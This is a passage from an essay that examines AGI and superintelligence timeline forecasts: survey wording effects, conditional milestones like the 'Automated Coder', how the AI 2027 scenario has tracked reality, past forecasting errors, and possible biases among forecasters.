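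An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every job. The survey's dates for the two should therefore be close, but they are 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the later date by saying that full automation also requires companies to adopt the technology. But the survey asked only when occupations could be automated, which doesn't depend on adoption. A more likely explanation is that people think of technical problems when they read "every task" and of judges, nurses and priests when they read "every occupation". If the wording alone can move the answer by 69 years, the 2047 date doesn't reflect a very stable belief.

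Wording affects other forecasts too. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of 750,000 depending on whether respondents were asked for a percentage or for odds of "1 in X".

Respondents to the 2023 survey also assessed an argument for an intelligence explosion, a loop in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast in less than five years. A narrow majority thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly right, although most respondents expected the machines that would start the loop to be decades away.

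AI Impacts ran a newer survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in 2024. According to its title, advanced AI will come "sooner than we thought". Even this survey is two years old.

### Milestones, conditions and assumptions

A forecaster may give different dates for different milestones. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 for this milestone and about the end of 2028 for SAR. A headline that says "Kokotajlo expects AI to take over in 2027" could therefore be right or wrong depending on which milestone the writer means.

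Erdil's dates are further apart. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at up to 20 percent, but his median date for full automation is 2040. Either number alone could mislead readers about how soon he expects major change. Mowshowitz adds that people sometimes use "timelines" to mean when a capability arrives, when it affects the physical world, or when humans can no longer change course.

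Nearly all of the short-timeline forecasts are conditional. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and its August dates also assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Christiano's one-in-three estimate assumes that developers do not slow down. If a forecaster gives SAR a 60 percent chance in 2027 assuming no slowdown, but also sees a 30 percent chance of a slowdown big enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60 percent, or 42 percent, which is less than even.

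A slowdown is a real possibility. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers don't decide what companies do, but the forecasters themselves are campaigning for a slowdown. If they succeed, their forecasts, which assume no slowdown, will never be tested.

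Models make a forecaster's assumptions visible, but they don't remove the need for judgement. The August update includes a simple one with three inputs, and Kokotajlo's values were:

- AI makes programmers 2 times as fast today.
- The gain above 1 doubles every 5 months.
- The Automated Coder arrives when programmers are 20 times as fast.

The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2 doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. If programmers are only 1.04 times as fast today, which Kokotajlo considers something like a lower bound, the gain starts at 0.04 and needs almost nine doublings, and the same formula gives a date in the spring of 2030. If the gain starts at 1 but doubling takes only 3.6 months, the figure Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, the date is late 2027.

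A median also doesn't show how unsure a forecaster is. In August, Eli Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, but he gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90 percent chance by October 2070. Kokotajlo's range was January 2027 to April 2030. They work on the same project with the same model, and they disagree mostly about how likely progress is to hit a problem that takes decades to solve.

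### How AI 2027 has held up

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Many readers still took the scenario as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. One author, Scott Alexander, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Another, Kokotajlo, moved his median from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing it.

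In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. At that pace, something that takes a year in the scenario would take about eighteen months. They raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July and gave a range of 70 to 90 percent in August.

The average covers very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would reach 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Progress in the length of coding tasks AI could complete was 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with the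 trajectory the project's model implied, or 0.66 times when compared with the one the project had drawn on its graph by mistake.

The most important measure for the scenario is how much AI speeds up software research. In February, this was about 17 percent of the prediction. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress as much as the scenario predicted for five months later. The change came partly from real progress and partly from a new way of estimating the number, since METR had access that the project lacked. The project graded its own work both times, but it published the spreadsheet, so others can at least check the scoring.

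The project's forecasts moved later after *AI 2027* came out, and by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters' medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. The August and November updates moved the dates earlier again.

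The April change came partly from new measurements of how fast AI was improving at long tasks, and partly from Kokotajlo's impression of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. He had thought an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, but the model impressed him so much that he lowered this to one year.

Forecasters should change their minds when they see new evidence. But a forecaster whose dates keep moving in the same direction was probably too slow to believe the earlier evidence, which is Mowshowitz's complaint about the people who revised their views in November. Three moves in one direction are too few to prove this, but they are a good reason not to treat the latest date as settled, because the last two came less than three months apart.

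### Older forecasts

In 1965, I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was. In 1998, Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century, which ends in about seven years.

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the heads of AI companies expected slightly faster progress. Todd suggests that what the company heads expected within six months tended to happen in six to eighteen.

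Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In December 2024 the median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI's AI solved one of the seven, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. The first report of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help by 2040. A solution in 2026 is consistent with that forecast, but few of the panel can have expected it so soon. Todd had given it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

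In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when the computation needed to train transformative AI would become affordable, and her median was about 2050. According to a retrospective quoted by a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how cheap chips would become, but they expected algorithms to improve by 30 percent a year when the true figure was about 200 percent. Over five years, 30 percent a year makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient, while 200 percent makes them 243 times as efficient, so this one error was enough to make the forecast wrong.

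Some well-known optimistic forecasts have failed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions. It had settled five by September, and only the prediction of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Hinton's that AI would soon do radiologists' work better than they do, which was his reason for advising an end to training them.

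Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also missed when he predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code in 2025. At Anthropic, AI passed that level by September 2026. This fits Todd's rule that company heads are roughly right but early, at least inside their own companies. The two scorecards disagree partly because the Ledger picks the most attention-grabbing predictions and counts a prediction that comes true a year late as false.

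Forecasters have underestimated AI progress on benchmarks and mathematical problems, where a program can check the answers. Todd notes that he and most others expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. Past underestimates of AI on tests are a reason to expect faster progress on tests than forecasters predict, but they are much weaker evidence on the most important question, whether AI will soon match a good manager or a clinical researcher.

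### Who makes the forecasts

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at AI companies. Company researchers may be better informed, because they see unreleased models and know how their own work has changed. But people who expect superintelligence soon are also more likely to take jobs at those companies, which would produce the same divide even if nobody had learned anything there.

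The culture around AI may influence these forecasts. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) argues that San Francisco's competitive AI scene amplifies any worry about AI, and recalls that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on the dates they gave. In an introduction to Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the economics writer Noah Smith says that belief in a fast takeoff is widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and people who work on safety. These groups read and talk to each other, so ten similar forecasts from them are much weaker evidence than ten similar forecasts made independently.

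Company heads have a financial reason to predict early arrival, because they need investors to pay for data centres now. It is harder to see how money would explain the other forecasts. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board but wants its researchers to pause work on algorithms. Erdil works at Google DeepMind but is one of the more cautious forecasters in the table.

Campaigners have interests as well. In its November post, the AI Futures Project calls for an urgent pause a few paragraphs after giving its new dates, and later dates would make the pause seem less urgent. The group may want the pause because it believes the dates, which would be reasonable, but readers can't tell whether that is the reason. Patel, at least, changed his mind after publicly arguing for a year and a half that models couldn't learn on the job.
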